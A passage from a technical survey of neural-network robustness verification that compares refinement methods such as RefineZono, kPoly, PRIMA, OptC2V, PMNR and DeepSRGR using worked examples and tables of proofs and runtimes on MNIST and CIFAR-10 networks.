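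D's ReLU is always on, so a tighter interval for D can help only as an extra constraint in a later LP. D is still a candidate, though MIPVerify would skip it.

For the fully connected MNIST networks, T was one second and β was 0.5. For the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, T was six seconds because the problems have more input variables and take longer to solve. In both cases θ and δ together covered all the candidates, so every neuron that could be positive got a solver call, and the ranking decided only which calls could run longer.

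Singh and colleagues tested the ranking by reversing it on the 9×200 network and keeping all other settings the same. The neurons with the largest rank sums then went first and got the full time limit. The average runtime hardly changed, but the analysis failed on two images that it had proven with the normal order. RefineZono proves 38% of the images on this network, so reversing the order lost about one proof in eighteen.

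This is weak support for the rule. Every candidate still got a solver call, so the test shows the effect of moving solver time between neurons but not how many neurons RefineZono could skip. The test also compares against the worst order the rule can produce. A random order would probably have lost fewer than two images, and a difference of two images on one network could be chance.

### What RefinePoly changes

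Singh and colleagues' kPoly paper refines every neuron that feeds a ReLU and can take a positive value. It minimises and maximises each one with an LP that combines DeepPoly's constraints with joint relaxations. It uses MILPs only when refining the neurons that feed the second ReLU layer, whereas RefineZono used them in three layers and limited the time by stopping most calls after at most one second. Müller and colleagues keep kPoly's schedule for fully connected networks and report that encoding more layers as MILPs does not scale on them.

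If DeepPoly alone cannot prove the property, RefinePoly also minimises the margin directly with an LP over the whole network. In the kPoly experiments on the convolutional networks, this final LP is the only refinement, so no hidden neuron gets a new interval.

In the 2022 version of the PRIMA paper, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues arrange these steps as a cascade. DeepPoly runs first. If it fails, the verifier adds joint relaxations for all layers and solves one LP for the margin. If this also fails, it turns to the slowest steps, which are tightening the joint relaxations, encoding the last layers as a MILP, and refining individual neurons. Refining a neuron also improves the joint relaxations, since their tightness depends on the intervals of the ReLU inputs. Images that DeepPoly can prove never reach the solver, which lowers the average runtime.

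ETH Zurich recommends different settings for the two kinds of network when the aim is precise but incomplete verification:

| Setting | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | `refinepoly`, or `refinegpupoly` with a GPU | the same |
| Parameter for grouping neurons in joint relaxations (`sparse_n`) | 100 | 100 |
| Time limit for the final LP | 100 s | 100 s |
| Neuron-wise refinement (`refine_neurons`) | on, with 10 s per LP and 10 s per MILP | not recommended |
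| MILP encoding of the last layers (`partial_milp`) | not recommended | last one or two linear layers, up to 100 neurons, 250 s |

Neuron-wise refinement is therefore a separate option. A user who selects `refinepoly` and follows the advice for convolutional networks gets no refined intervals in the hidden layers. The MILP for the last layers bounds the margin instead of refining these intervals, and uses binary variables for a limited number of ReLUs.

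The recommended limit of ten seconds per problem is ten times the default for an LP or a MILP. On the 9×200 network, the seven layers after the first give 2,800 problems. With one problem per core, these would take 1,400 seconds on 20 cores if they all ran to the limit. Müller and colleagues measured an average of 395 seconds on a 20-core machine, but that average includes the images that the cascade settled early.

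Time limits make the results depend on the hardware, as the documentation warns. A slower processor does less work before the limit, so a proof that succeeds on one machine can fail on another, which can change the number of proven images a paper reports. The 2019 experiments on the larger fully connected networks ran on a 10-core desktop processor.

### The 2019 measurements

For each network, Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images and removed those the network misclassified. They chose radii at which RefineZono could no longer give a complete answer within a feasible time. The table shows the share of the remaining images each method proved robust and the average time per image. The last column gives the seconds RefineZono adds to DeepPoly's runtime, divided by the gain in the share of images proved robust.

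| Network | Trained for robustness | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | Added seconds per additional image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | yes | 0.07 | 38%, 0.6 s | 53%, 0.3 s | 53%, 381 s | no gain |
| MNIST 6×100 | no | 0.02 | 31%, 0.6 s | 47%, 0.2 s | 67%, 194 s | 970 |
| MNIST 9×100 | no | 0.02 | 28%, 1.0 s | 44%, 0.3 s | 59%, 246 s | 1,600 |
| MNIST 6×200 | no | 0.015 | 13%, 1.8 s | 32%, 0.5 s | 39%, 567 s | 8,100 |
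| MNIST 9×200 | no | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s | 10,300 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | no | 0.12 | 7%, 1.4 s | 13%, 6.0 s | 21%, 748 s | 9,300 |
| MNIST ConvBig | yes | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s | 6,600 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | yes | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s | 97%, 665 s | no gain |
| CIFAR-10 6×100 | no | 0.0012 | 31%, 4.0 s | 46%, 0.6 s | 46%, 765 s | no gain |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | yes | 0.03 | 17%, 5.8 s | 21%, 20 s | 21%, 550 s | no gain |

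On 6×100, for example, running RefineZono on 100 images would take about 19,400 seconds longer than running DeepPoly and prove 20 more, or 970 seconds (16 minutes) per additional image. On 9×200, each additional image takes almost three hours. The table gives whole percentages, so these times are rough where the gain is small. ConvBig's gain of two points could be anywhere between one and three, so each additional image could take between 4,400 and 13,200 seconds.

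Doubling the layer width increased the runtime per point gained more than adding depth did. Going from 6×100 to 9×100 multiplied it by about 1.7, while going from 6×100 to 6×200 multiplied it by about eight, because the runtime tripled and the gain shrank from 20 points to seven. The radii are not the same for all of these networks, so the effects of width and depth are hard to separate.

On 9×200, MIPVerify would have to compute the intervals with LPs alone, which takes more than 20 minutes per image before the final MILP begins.

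A second set of measurements from the same year uses ten times as many images. In the kPoly paper, Singh and colleagues ran DeepPoly and RefineZono on the first 1,000 test images and counted the proofs among the correctly classified ones:

| Network | Correctly classified | ε | DeepPoly | RefineZono | Added seconds per additional image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 960 | 0.026 | 160, 0.3 s | 312, 310 s | 2,000 |
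| MNIST 9×100 | 947 | 0.026 | 182, 0.4 s | 304, 411 s | 3,200 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 972 | 0.015 | 292, 0.5 s | 341, 570 s | 11,300 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 950 | 0.015 | 259, 0.9 s | 316, 860 s | 14,300 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 980 | 0.12 | 158, 3 s | 179, 707 s | 32,900 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 929 | 0.3 | 711, 21 s | 648, 285 s | 63 fewer proofs |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 630 | 2/255 | 359, 4 s | 347, 716 s | 12 fewer proofs |
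| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 631 | 2/255 | 421, 43 s | 305, 592 s | 116 fewer proofs |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 290 | 8/255 | 243, 12 s | 243, 27 s | no gain |

Three MNIST networks appear in both tables with the same radius, and their gains are smaller on the larger sample. The gain falls from eight points to six on 9×200 and from eight points to two on ConvSmall. On ConvSmall, the time per additional verified image more than triples, to about nine hours. The first 100 images seem to overstate RefineZono's gains, so the larger sample gives a better estimate.

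On three networks, RefineZono proved robustness for fewer images than DeepPoly and took at least 13 times as long. All three were trained for robustness, and on convolutional networks RefineZono refines only the last few layers. DeepZ analyses the earlier layers, and the solver may not be able to recover the precision that DeepZ loses there compared with DeepPoly. Figures from ETH Zurich for a ConvBig network suggest that this loss grows with the radius ε. Both methods prove robustness for 97% of the images at ε = 0.1. At 0.2, DeepZ proves 79% and DeepPoly 78%, and at 0.3, DeepZ proves 37% and DeepPoly 43%.

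### Why networks trained for robustness take less time

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of RefineZono's runtime. In the first table, RefineZono takes 193 seconds on ConvBig, which has about 35,000 neurons, at a radius of 0.2. With the same settings, it takes 748 seconds, almost four times as long, on ConvSmall, which has only 3,604 neurons, at a smaller radius of 0.12. The three longest runtimes are all for networks that were not trained for robustness.

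According to Singh and colleagues, this is because few neurons qualify for refinement in a network trained for robustness, so RefineZono makes fewer solver calls. Each call is also easier, because fewer of the earlier ReLUs are unstable.

A larger radius can cancel this advantage, because it widens every interval in the network and makes more ReLUs unstable. The robustly trained 5×100 network and the normally trained 6×100 network have the same number of neurons. RefineZono took 381 seconds on the first at radius 0.07 and 194 seconds on the second at radius 0.02.

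There is also less room for improvement on these networks. RefineZono improved on DeepPoly by two points on one of the four robustly trained networks in the first table and did not improve on it for the other three. On ConvSuper, DeepPoly had already proven 97%. Liao and colleagues found the same contrast with newer verifiers, which left about half the images undecided on a normally trained MNIST network with 500 ReLUs. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs that was trained to be easy to verify, they left none undecided after two seconds per image, but that network classifies only 29% of its images correctly. Müller and colleagues argue that normally trained networks are the more relevant test because training for certification reduces accuracy.

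### Small networks, where the solver can finish

RefineZono can also run as a complete verifier. It first analyses the whole network with DeepZ and, if the result is inconclusive, encodes the full network as one MILP using DeepZ's intervals. On a small MNIST network with 160 neurons, Singh and colleagues chose a radius at which DeepZ proved fewer than 40% of the images. The complete version proved 85% and took 28 seconds per image on average. Each additional image proved therefore took at most about 62 seconds, far less than on any of the larger networks.

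The experiment also compares three ways to get the intervals for the MILP. The average time per image was 123 seconds with interval arithmetic and 35 seconds with LPs. All three versions proved the same 85%. DeepZ is faster because it produces fairly tight intervals without a solver.

Splitting the input region can make a network manageable too. The ACAS Xu networks, which are designed to avoid collisions between aircraft, are small and have only five inputs each. For one hard property of a network with six layers of 50 neurons, Singh and colleagues split the input region into 6,300 smaller boxes and proved the property on each. The proof took 227 seconds, less than a quarter of the fastest earlier verifier's time. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so splitting its input region this way would produce far too many boxes.

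### DeepZ starts behind DeepPoly

DeepZ's bounds are usually looser than DeepPoly's, so in both tables part of the solver's work goes into catching up.

The gap between DeepZ and DeepPoly comes from the shapes they use at an unstable ReLU. DeepZ encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). The vertical distance between them is |l|u/(u − l) over an interval of length u − l, so the area is |l|u. DeepPoly's relaxation has the area min(|l|, u)·(u − l)/2. DeepZ's area is therefore the smaller of |l| and u times the larger, while DeepPoly's is the smaller times their average. DeepPoly's area is never larger, and the two are equal only if |l| = u. For the interval [−1, 3], DeepZ has an area of 3 and DeepPoly 2. DeepZ's shape also allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. A smaller area does not guarantee a tighter bound later in the network, and DeepZ beat DeepPoly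 by one point on ConvBig.

On 9×200, DeepZ proved 12% of the images and RefineZono 38%, so refinement added 26 points. DeepPoly proved 30% without any solver, so 18 of those 26 points only brought DeepZ level with DeepPoly. On 5×100 and on the CIFAR-10 network 6×100, refinement added 15 points to DeepZ, just enough to match DeepPoly. The table marks such ties as "No gain".

This gives some reason to expect more from refining DeepPoly itself, as Singh and colleagues did in 2019, but their numbers don't show how large the gain would be. The 26 points that refinement added to DeepZ can't just be added to DeepPoly's 30%, because DeepPoly may already prove many of the same images. The percentages also don't show whether RefineZono proved every image that DeepPoly did, so running both and accepting either proof could verify more than RefineZono's 38%.

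### No published test isolates the refinement of DeepPoly

One could measure what refinement gains for the extra time by running DeepPoly twice on the same images and machine, once alone and once with neuron-wise LP and MILP refinement, with no joint relaxations in either run. The kPoly (2019) and PRIMA (2021) papers do not tabulate this comparison, and neither does ERAN's documentation.

The kPoly paper has the closest experiment, though it addresses a different question. Singh and colleagues ran their verifier on the first 100 regions for the MNIST network ConvSmall, using triangle relaxations instead of joint ones. It proved 20 of them in an average of nine seconds. Because the verifier refines no hidden neurons in convolutional networks, this experiment measures only the final LP for the margin.

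The first 2019 table covers the same network and radius, so the result can still be compared with RefineZono's. In that table, DeepPoly proved 13% of images in 6 seconds and RefineZono 21% in 748 seconds. The image sets may differ slightly, but a single LP stage on top of DeepPoly's bounds seems to have matched almost all of RefineZono's gain on this network in about a hundredth of the time. If a few extra seconds per image prove seven more images out of 100, each additional proof takes less than 100 seconds, compared with 9,300 for RefineZono. The final LP is therefore sensible to try first on a convolutional network. The comparison might come out differently on fully connected networks, where neuron-wise refinement works on almost every layer, and the kPoly paper doesn't report this LP run for them.

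Müller and colleagues report that neuron-wise refinement is time-intensive. When they replaced an exact method for computing joint relaxations with their faster approximate one, the runtime of the refinement fell by 70% and it verified 3% more images. Both runs used refinement, so the experiment compares two ways of computing its constraints. Their chart of runtime against precision has a separate point for RefinePoly on a fully connected network, but it is based on 100 images, while the other methods ran on 1,000, and they give no numbers for it in the text.

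In ERAN's table of results, refinement is on for all four fully connected networks and off for every convolutional one, so no network appears with both settings. On the fully connected networks, the full system verifies far more images than DeepPoly alone. On 6×100, for example, it verifies 510 of the 960 correctly classified images, compared with 160 for DeepPoly. The joint relaxations and the refined intervals both contribute to this difference, but these results don't show how much each contributes.

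### How the 2019 times look now

The runtimes above were measured with 2019 solvers and processors. In July 2025, Liao and colleagues published results for α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, on several of the same MNIST networks with the same radii and a limit of ten seconds per image. On 9×200, α,β-CROWN proved 35% of the images in an average of 6.8 seconds, compared with 32% (316 of the first 1,000) in 860 seconds for RefineZono. On 6×200, it proved 46% in 6.5 seconds, compared with 34% in 570 seconds.

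RefineZono remains competitive on one network, 9×100, where it proved 30%. On that network, α,β-CROWN proved 23% with the ten-second limit and 28% with a 2,000-second limit. The two studies used different machines and probably different numbers of images, so the two-point gap means little. Still, the results suggest that on this network extra time for branch and bound helped no more than time for refining neurons.

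A version of α,β-CROWN combines the two approaches by first computing very accurate intervals for the early neurons with full MILPs, as RefineZono did, and then starting branch and bound from those intervals. Liao and colleagues call this technique very slow and say it is limited to networks with about 2,000 ReLUs. The 9×200 network, with 1,600 ReLUs, is close to that limit.

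## Why do LP bounds stop improving, and what do joint constraints on several ReLUs add?

Once a verifier has solved an LP for every neuron, solving more of the same LPs does not tighten the bounds. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that these LPs give the best bounds available to any method that relaxes each ReLU separately, and measured how far these bounds are from the exact answer.

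LP bounds stop improving after one pass through the network. The first layer's intervals are already exact, so its triangles are fixed. An LP then finds the tightest interval that the earlier layers' triangles allow for each neuron in the next layer, and these intervals fix that layer's triangles in turn. A second pass therefore cannot shrink any interval or triangle. DeepPoly, CROWN and DeepZ use looser shapes than the triangle, so they cannot give tighter bounds than the LP.

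Salman and colleagues showed that verifiers that work on the dual problem have the same limit, even if they start from the dual of the exact problem, which uses the ReLUs themselves instead of their triangle relaxations.

### How far the limit is from the exact answer

Salman and colleagues compared several methods on the MNIST test set. LP-GREEDY is a fast, solver-free method from the same family as DeepPoly. LP-ALL solves LPs for every hidden neuron and then for the margins, so it reaches the limit. To get exact answers, they ran MIPVerify's MILP for up to one hour, and they also searched for misclassified images with a gradient-based attack. The table shows the share of test images that each method proved robust, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column shows the share for which neither the attack nor the MILP found a counterexample.

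| Training | ε | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | MILP | No counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| For certification | 0.3 | 33.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 40.2% |

On the normally trained network at ε = 0.03, the LPs added 10 percentage points to the share of images verified as robust, and the MILP added another 17. The MILP ran out of time on some images, so the true share of robust images is between 51.3% and 79.6%. The LPs therefore recovered at most about 37% of the robust images that the fast method had missed.

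The MILP finished on the networks trained for certification, so the gaps in the last two rows are exact. At ε = 0.3 the gap is only 0.4 points, but that network misclassifies 39% of the unmodified test images.

A second experiment measured the largest radius each method could certify. On MNIST networks with normal or PGD training, the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. The experiment used only ten images per dataset, and the attack may miss adversarial examples at smaller radii, so part of the gap may not come from looseness in the LPs.

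The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes. Practical networks can have millions of neurons, and each neuron needs its own LPs.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, by Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, compares DeepPoly with solving LPs for every neuron, using the same images and the same machine. The kPoly and PRIMA papers lack such a comparison, although this one leaves out MILPs. On the 9×200 network, DeepPoly proved 259 of the 950 correctly classified images at 5.6 seconds per image, and the LPs proved 307 at 2,825 seconds per image. On average, the LPs took more than 15 extra hours for each additional image proved. The implementation handled one neuron at a time, so a parallel version would be faster, but it would prove the same 307 images.

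### One constraint on two ReLUs

Salman and colleagues attribute part of the remaining looseness to dependencies within a layer, which the triangle relaxation misses because it treats each ReLU separately. Singh and colleagues capture some of these dependencies with k-ReLU, which relaxes k ReLUs jointly and reduces to the triangle relaxation when k = 1.

Their example uses the ReLU outputs p and q from earlier. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let

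x₃ = x₁ + x₂,  x₄ = x₁ − x₂,  p = ReLU(x₃),  q = ReLU(x₄),  x₇ = p + 2q.

(The running example used the names x₃ and x₄ for different neurons.) DeepPoly substitutes the upper bounds p ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and q ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1, which gives

x₇ ≤ 3 + 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 5.

The bound of 5 is reached at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. At this input, x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 2, so the true ReLU outputs are p = 0 and q = 2, and x₇ = 4. The triangle for p allows p = 1 at x₃ = 0, which raises x₇ to 5. An LP with both triangles also returns 5, because p = 1 and q = 2 satisfy both triangles at this input.

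The dependency that the triangles miss here is |x₃| + |x₄| ≤ 2, which holds for all inputs in the box. A real ReLU satisfies 2p − x₃ = |x₃|, since the left side is x₃ when the ReLU is on and −x₃ when it is off. The same holds for q and x₄, so the dependency becomes a linear constraint:

2p + 2q − x₃ − x₄ ≤ 2.

At the false point, where p = 1 and q = 2, the left side is 4, so the constraint excludes that point. Since x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, the constraint also implies that p + q ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. Adding q ≤ 2 gives x₇ ≤ 4, which is exact. Proving p + q ≤ 2 needed a MILP earlier, but with this constraint an LP is enough.

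### How kPoly builds the constraints

kPoly, the verifier that combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly, finds such constraints automatically:

1. It divides the layer's unstable ReLUs into groups of k, putting those with the largest triangle areas together.
2. For each group, it computes upper bounds on all sums of the ReLU inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, using DeepPoly's back-substitution. For two inputs, these are the upper and lower bounds on x₃, x₄, x₃ + x₄ and x₃ − x₄.
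3. It splits the region that these bounds describe into one case for each combination of ReLUs being on or off. In each case, the outputs are linear functions of the inputs.
4. It computes the convex hull of all the cases, which is the smallest convex set that contains them, and adds the hull's inequalities to the LP.

In the example, the bounds from step 2 describe a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2) in the plane of x₃ and x₄. Splitting it into four cases adds one more corner, at the origin. When each of these five points is extended with its outputs p and q, their convex hull has five sides. Four are the lower sides of the triangles, p ≥ 0, p ≥ x₃, q ≥ 0 and q ≥ x₄, and the fifth is the joint constraint. The upper sides of the triangles follow from these five, so they are no longer needed.

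All the extra precision comes from step 2. If kPoly used only the intervals of x₃ and x₄, the region would be a square instead of a diamond, and the hull would be equivalent to the two separate triangles.

In the worst case, computing the hull takes time exponential in k. There are 3ᵏ − 1 sums to bound and 2ᵏ cases, and the hull has 2k dimensions. Going from k = 2 to k = 5 raises the number of sums from 8 to 242, cases from 4 to 32, and dimensions from 4 to 10. For k = 5, kPoly therefore computes a separate hull for each of the ten groups of three ReLUs within the five. This is looser than the full hull but tighter than using groups of three that don't overlap.

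Joint constraints still miss most dependencies, because they link only ReLUs in the same group. A layer with 200 unstable ReLUs has 19,900 pairs, and dividing it into groups of two covers 100 of them. The choice of groups mattered little in the one test that Singh and colleagues report. On the first 100 images for the MNIST network ConvSmall, kPoly proved 35 with its own grouping, 34 with random groups, and 20 with only triangles.

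They also measured how much k changes the bounds on the 9×200 network. They pushed a box of radius 0.015 through it and computed the volume of the box that encloses all possible outputs:

| k | Volume of the output box | Average width per output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 29 |
| 2 | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10⁵ | 3.5 |

The network has ten outputs, so the last column is the tenth root of the volume. A volume seven orders of magnitude smaller means each output's interval is about five times narrower. Going from two ReLUs to three helps much less than going from one to two.

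### Adding a ReLU's inputs to its relaxation

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tighten the bounds beyond the limit without grouping ReLUs. The triangle relaxation gives the same upper bound to any two inputs with the same weighted sum, whereas their relaxation relates the output directly to the individual inputs in that sum.

This is enough to prove the running example, where both DeepPoly and the LP returned −0.5. Its only unstable ReLU is q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 − q. When x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], the tightest convex set around q as a function of both inputs has two upper sides:

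q ≤ x₁ + 1  and  q ≤ 1 − x₂.

The triangle's upper side, q ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, is the average of the two bounds. Using the first bound gives a margin of at least x₂ + 1.5 ≥ 0.5, which is the exact minimum.

A ReLU with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes time linear in the number of inputs, so a verifier can add only those it needs. OptC2V solves an LP with the triangle relaxation, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and solves the LP again, for three rounds per bound.

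FastC2V tightens bounds without an LP solver. It runs DeepPoly and reconstructs the neuron values that give the worst case. If a ReLU's value violates one of the new inequalities, FastC2V replaces that ReLU's upper bound with the violated inequality, then repeats the back-substitution. In the running example, DeepPoly's worst case is x₁ = x₂ = −1 with q = 1. This violates q ≤ x₁ + 1, which requires q ≤ 0 at that point. Substituting the inequality raises the lower bound from −0.5 to 0.5.

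### How many more images the tighter relaxations prove

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested their methods on the networks, radii and images from the kPoly experiments and took kPoly's counts from its paper. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time per image. The last column gives the number of images for which their gradient-based attack found no counterexample.

| Network | DeepPoly | LP for every neuron | kPoly | FastC2V | OptC2V | Not broken |
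|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 160, 0.7 s | 201, 51 s | 441, 307 s | 279, 8.7 s | 429, 137 s | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 182, 1.4 s | 223, 386 s | 369, 171 s | 269, 19 s | 384, 759 s | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 292, 2.4 s | 344, 218 s | 574, 187 s | 477, 25 s | 601, 403 s | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 259, 5.6 s | 307, 2,825 s | 506, 464 s | 392, 57 s | 528, 3,451 s | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 162, 0.9 s | 242, 23 s | 347, 477 s | 274, 5.3 s | 436, 55 s | 746 |
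| MNIST ConvBig | 652, 7.4 s | 743, 25 s | 736, 40 s | 691, 16 s | 771, 102 s | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 359, 2.8 s | 373, 38 s | 399, 86 s | 390, 15 s | 398, 105 s | 482 |

The kPoly runs used different machines from the rest, so small differences in running time mean little. The DeepPoly implementations also differ. On MNIST ConvBig, DeepPoly verified 652 images here and 711 in the kPoly paper.

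On the fully connected networks, joint constraints verify many more images than DeepPoly, while separate triangles add few, even with an LP for every neuron. On 9×200, kPoly verified 247 more images than DeepPoly, and the LPs verified 48 more than DeepPoly. Part of kPoly's gain comes from the MILPs it uses in one early layer. Each additional proof took kPoly about 1,800 seconds, compared with 14,300 for RefineZono. On MNIST ConvBig, however, the LPs verified seven more images than kPoly, which does not refine the hidden intervals in convolutional networks.

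kPoly gained less on networks trained for robustness. It proved 25 more images than DeepPoly on MNIST ConvBig, 40 more on CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 38 more on CIFAR-10 ConvBig and two more on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. On the ResNet it was also slower than RefineZono, at 91 seconds against 27.

FastC2V proved more images than the LPs on every network except MNIST ConvBig, and was faster on all of them. On 9×200, it took about 370 seconds for each additional image it proved beyond DeepPoly. OptC2V beat kPoly on five of the seven networks, but on 9×200 it took almost an hour per image and still left 383 images that it could not prove and the attack could not break. Since kPoly captures dependencies between ReLUs and OptC2V does not, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining them.

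PRIMA, the successor to kPoly, computes the convex hulls approximately. With PRIMA's constraints, ERAN completed 510 proofs on 6×100, 69 more than kPoly. On 9×200, PRIMA took 395 seconds per image and kPoly took 464, but PRIMA ran on twice as many cores, so the hardware could explain this difference.

### Joint constraints for only a few neurons

kPoly and PRIMA compute joint constraints throughout the network, although many of them may have little effect on the margin. Shmuel and Katz proposed in 2026 to compute them only for two or three neurons at a time, in a method called partial multi-neuron relaxation (PMNR).

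PMNR first runs DeepPoly, then scores each unstable neuron by estimating how wide the output's range would be if that neuron were fixed on or off. The scoring adapts a rule that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. PMNR picks the layer with the highest total score and takes its two or three highest-scoring neurons.

PMNR does not compute a convex hull. It fixes the left side of each joint inequality in advance and searches only for the smallest valid constant on the right. For p and q from the example, one of its templates is

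(p − 0.5x₃) + (q − 0.5x₄) ≤ d.

With d = 1, this is kPoly's joint constraint divided by two. To find d, PMNR bounds the left side separately for each on/off combination of the ReLUs and keeps the weakest bound. Two neurons need eight inequalities, however large the network is. PMNR then tightens the intervals with LPs that include the new inequalities, and repeats the whole procedure up to ten times.

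Shmuel and Katz built PMNR into Marabou, a complete verifier that splits cases when its bounds are inconclusive. PMNR replaced only the first DeepPoly run, and Marabou still used DeepPoly after each split. They compared this version with standard Marabou and with PMNR-ALL, which computes joint constraints for almost all unstable neurons. Each query could run for up to 14,100 seconds on a dual-core machine. A query counted as solved if Marabou proved the property or found a counterexample, and the times are averages over the solved queries.

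| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | PMNR-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU 5×100 | 100 | 97, 129 s | 100, 67 s | 40, 5,003 s |
| Leaky ReLU 8×100 | 100 | 33, 501 s | 98, 294 s | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU 14×28 | 36 | 26, 16 s | 29, 1,321 s | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18, 6,742 s | 18, 6,138 s | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10, 46 s | 29, 54 s | 36, 6,485 s |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18, 19 s | 27, 22 s | 18, 50 s |
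| All | 344 | 202, 751 s | 301, 619 s | 94, 4,622 s |

PMNR solved 99 more queries than standard Marabou, 65 of them on the 8×100 network. It was slower on many easy queries because DeepPoly's bounds were already tight enough. PMNR-ALL usually ran out of time, but it solved all 36 queries on the network with bilinear and softmax layers, seven more than PMNR, so a few neurons are not always enough.

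The evidence is narrow. The 36 queries for each of the last four networks all concern a single MNIST image. The researchers used their own PMNR-ALL to represent methods that constrain every neuron, and left a direct comparison with kPoly and PRIMA to future work.

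## How does the spurious region guide refinement?

RefinePoly's intervals must hold for every input in the box. LPs with this requirement are subject to the limit that Salman and colleagues proved, unless they also use joint constraints or binary variables. DeepSRGR, by Yang and colleagues, instead adds the negation of the property to the constraints, so each LP bounds a neuron only over the inputs that might still violate the property. The resulting intervals are often much narrower, and DeepSRGR then reruns DeepPoly with them.

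Refinement guided by the spurious region is a proof by contradiction. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, write it as a minimisation. A margin's minimum over the whole box is zero or less exactly when its minimum over only the inputs where the margin is zero or less is also zero or less. If there are no such inputs, the second minimum counts as +∞. A verifier can therefore ignore every input that is certainly safe.

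DeepSRGR examines the region of points that satisfy both DeepPoly's constraints and the negated property. Yang and colleagues call this region spurious if it contains no real counterexample, and DeepSRGR tries to prove that it is spurious.

### The running example with the property negated

In the running example, x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, and the property is y₂ − y₁ > 0. DeepPoly and the LP both stop at a lower bound of −0.5. DeepSRGR adds the constraint y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. Together with DeepPoly's upper bound on y₁, this gives

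x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 ≤ y₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, and therefore x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3.

Within the input box, only a small triangle with corners (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, −2/3) satisfies this. DeepSRGR solves six LPs, a minimum and a maximum for each of x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂:

| Neuron | Interval for all inputs | Interval inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| x₂ | [−1, 1] | [−1, −2/3] |
| x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−1/3, 1] |

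DeepPoly then runs on the smaller input box, which has a twelfth of the original area. The ReLU is still unstable, but its upper bound is now y₁ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25, and the overshoot at x₁ − x₂ = 0 has fallen from 1 to 0.25. Back-substitution gives

y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25 ≥ −0.25 − 1.75 + 2.25 = 0.25.

Any input with a margin of zero or less would therefore have a margin of at least 0.25. This is impossible, so the region is empty and the property holds.

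The new bounds hold only inside the spurious region. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, which lies outside it, y₁ is 2, above the new upper bound of 1.75. The true margin there is 0.5, below the minimum of 0.75 given by the new linear bound. A verifier can reuse RefinePoly's intervals for any other question about the same box, but it must discard DeepSRGR's once it has dealt with the region, keeping only the conclusion that the margin is positive for every input.

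### The algorithm step by step

A classifier is not robust if at least one wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one somewhere in the box. An LP requires all its constraints to hold at once, so it cannot express this "or" over labels. DeepSRGR therefore handles one wrong label, or rival, at a time. The correct label's score is y_c and the rival's is y_t.

1. Run DeepPoly on the whole box and compute a lower bound on each margin. Every rival with a positive bound is out. If no rivals are left, the network is robust.
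2. Pick one of the remaining rivals and start again from the results of step 1. Add the constraint y_c − y_t ≤ 0. For every rival s that an earlier pass has ruled out, also add y_c − y_s ≥ 0.
3. Ask the LP solver whether any point satisfies all the constraints. If not, this rival is out, and DeepSRGR returns to step 2 for the next one.
4. If there is such a point, minimise and maximise every input neuron and the input of every unstable ReLU.
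5. If the new interval of a ReLU's input no longer crosses zero, fix the ReLU as on or off for the rest of this region.
6. Rerun DeepPoly on the smaller input box, using the LP intervals and the fixed ReLUs.
7. If the margin's lower bound is now positive, the rival is out. Otherwise go back to step 3 with the new constraints.
8. After N rounds without success, return "unknown". Yang and colleagues set N to 5.

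In step 6, DeepPoly does not recompute the intervals of the neurons that the LPs have just bounded. DeepPoly's linear bounds normally imply its intervals, but the LP intervals can be tighter than those the linear bounds imply. From the second round on, DeepSRGR therefore works with the points that satisfy both the linear bounds and the LP intervals.

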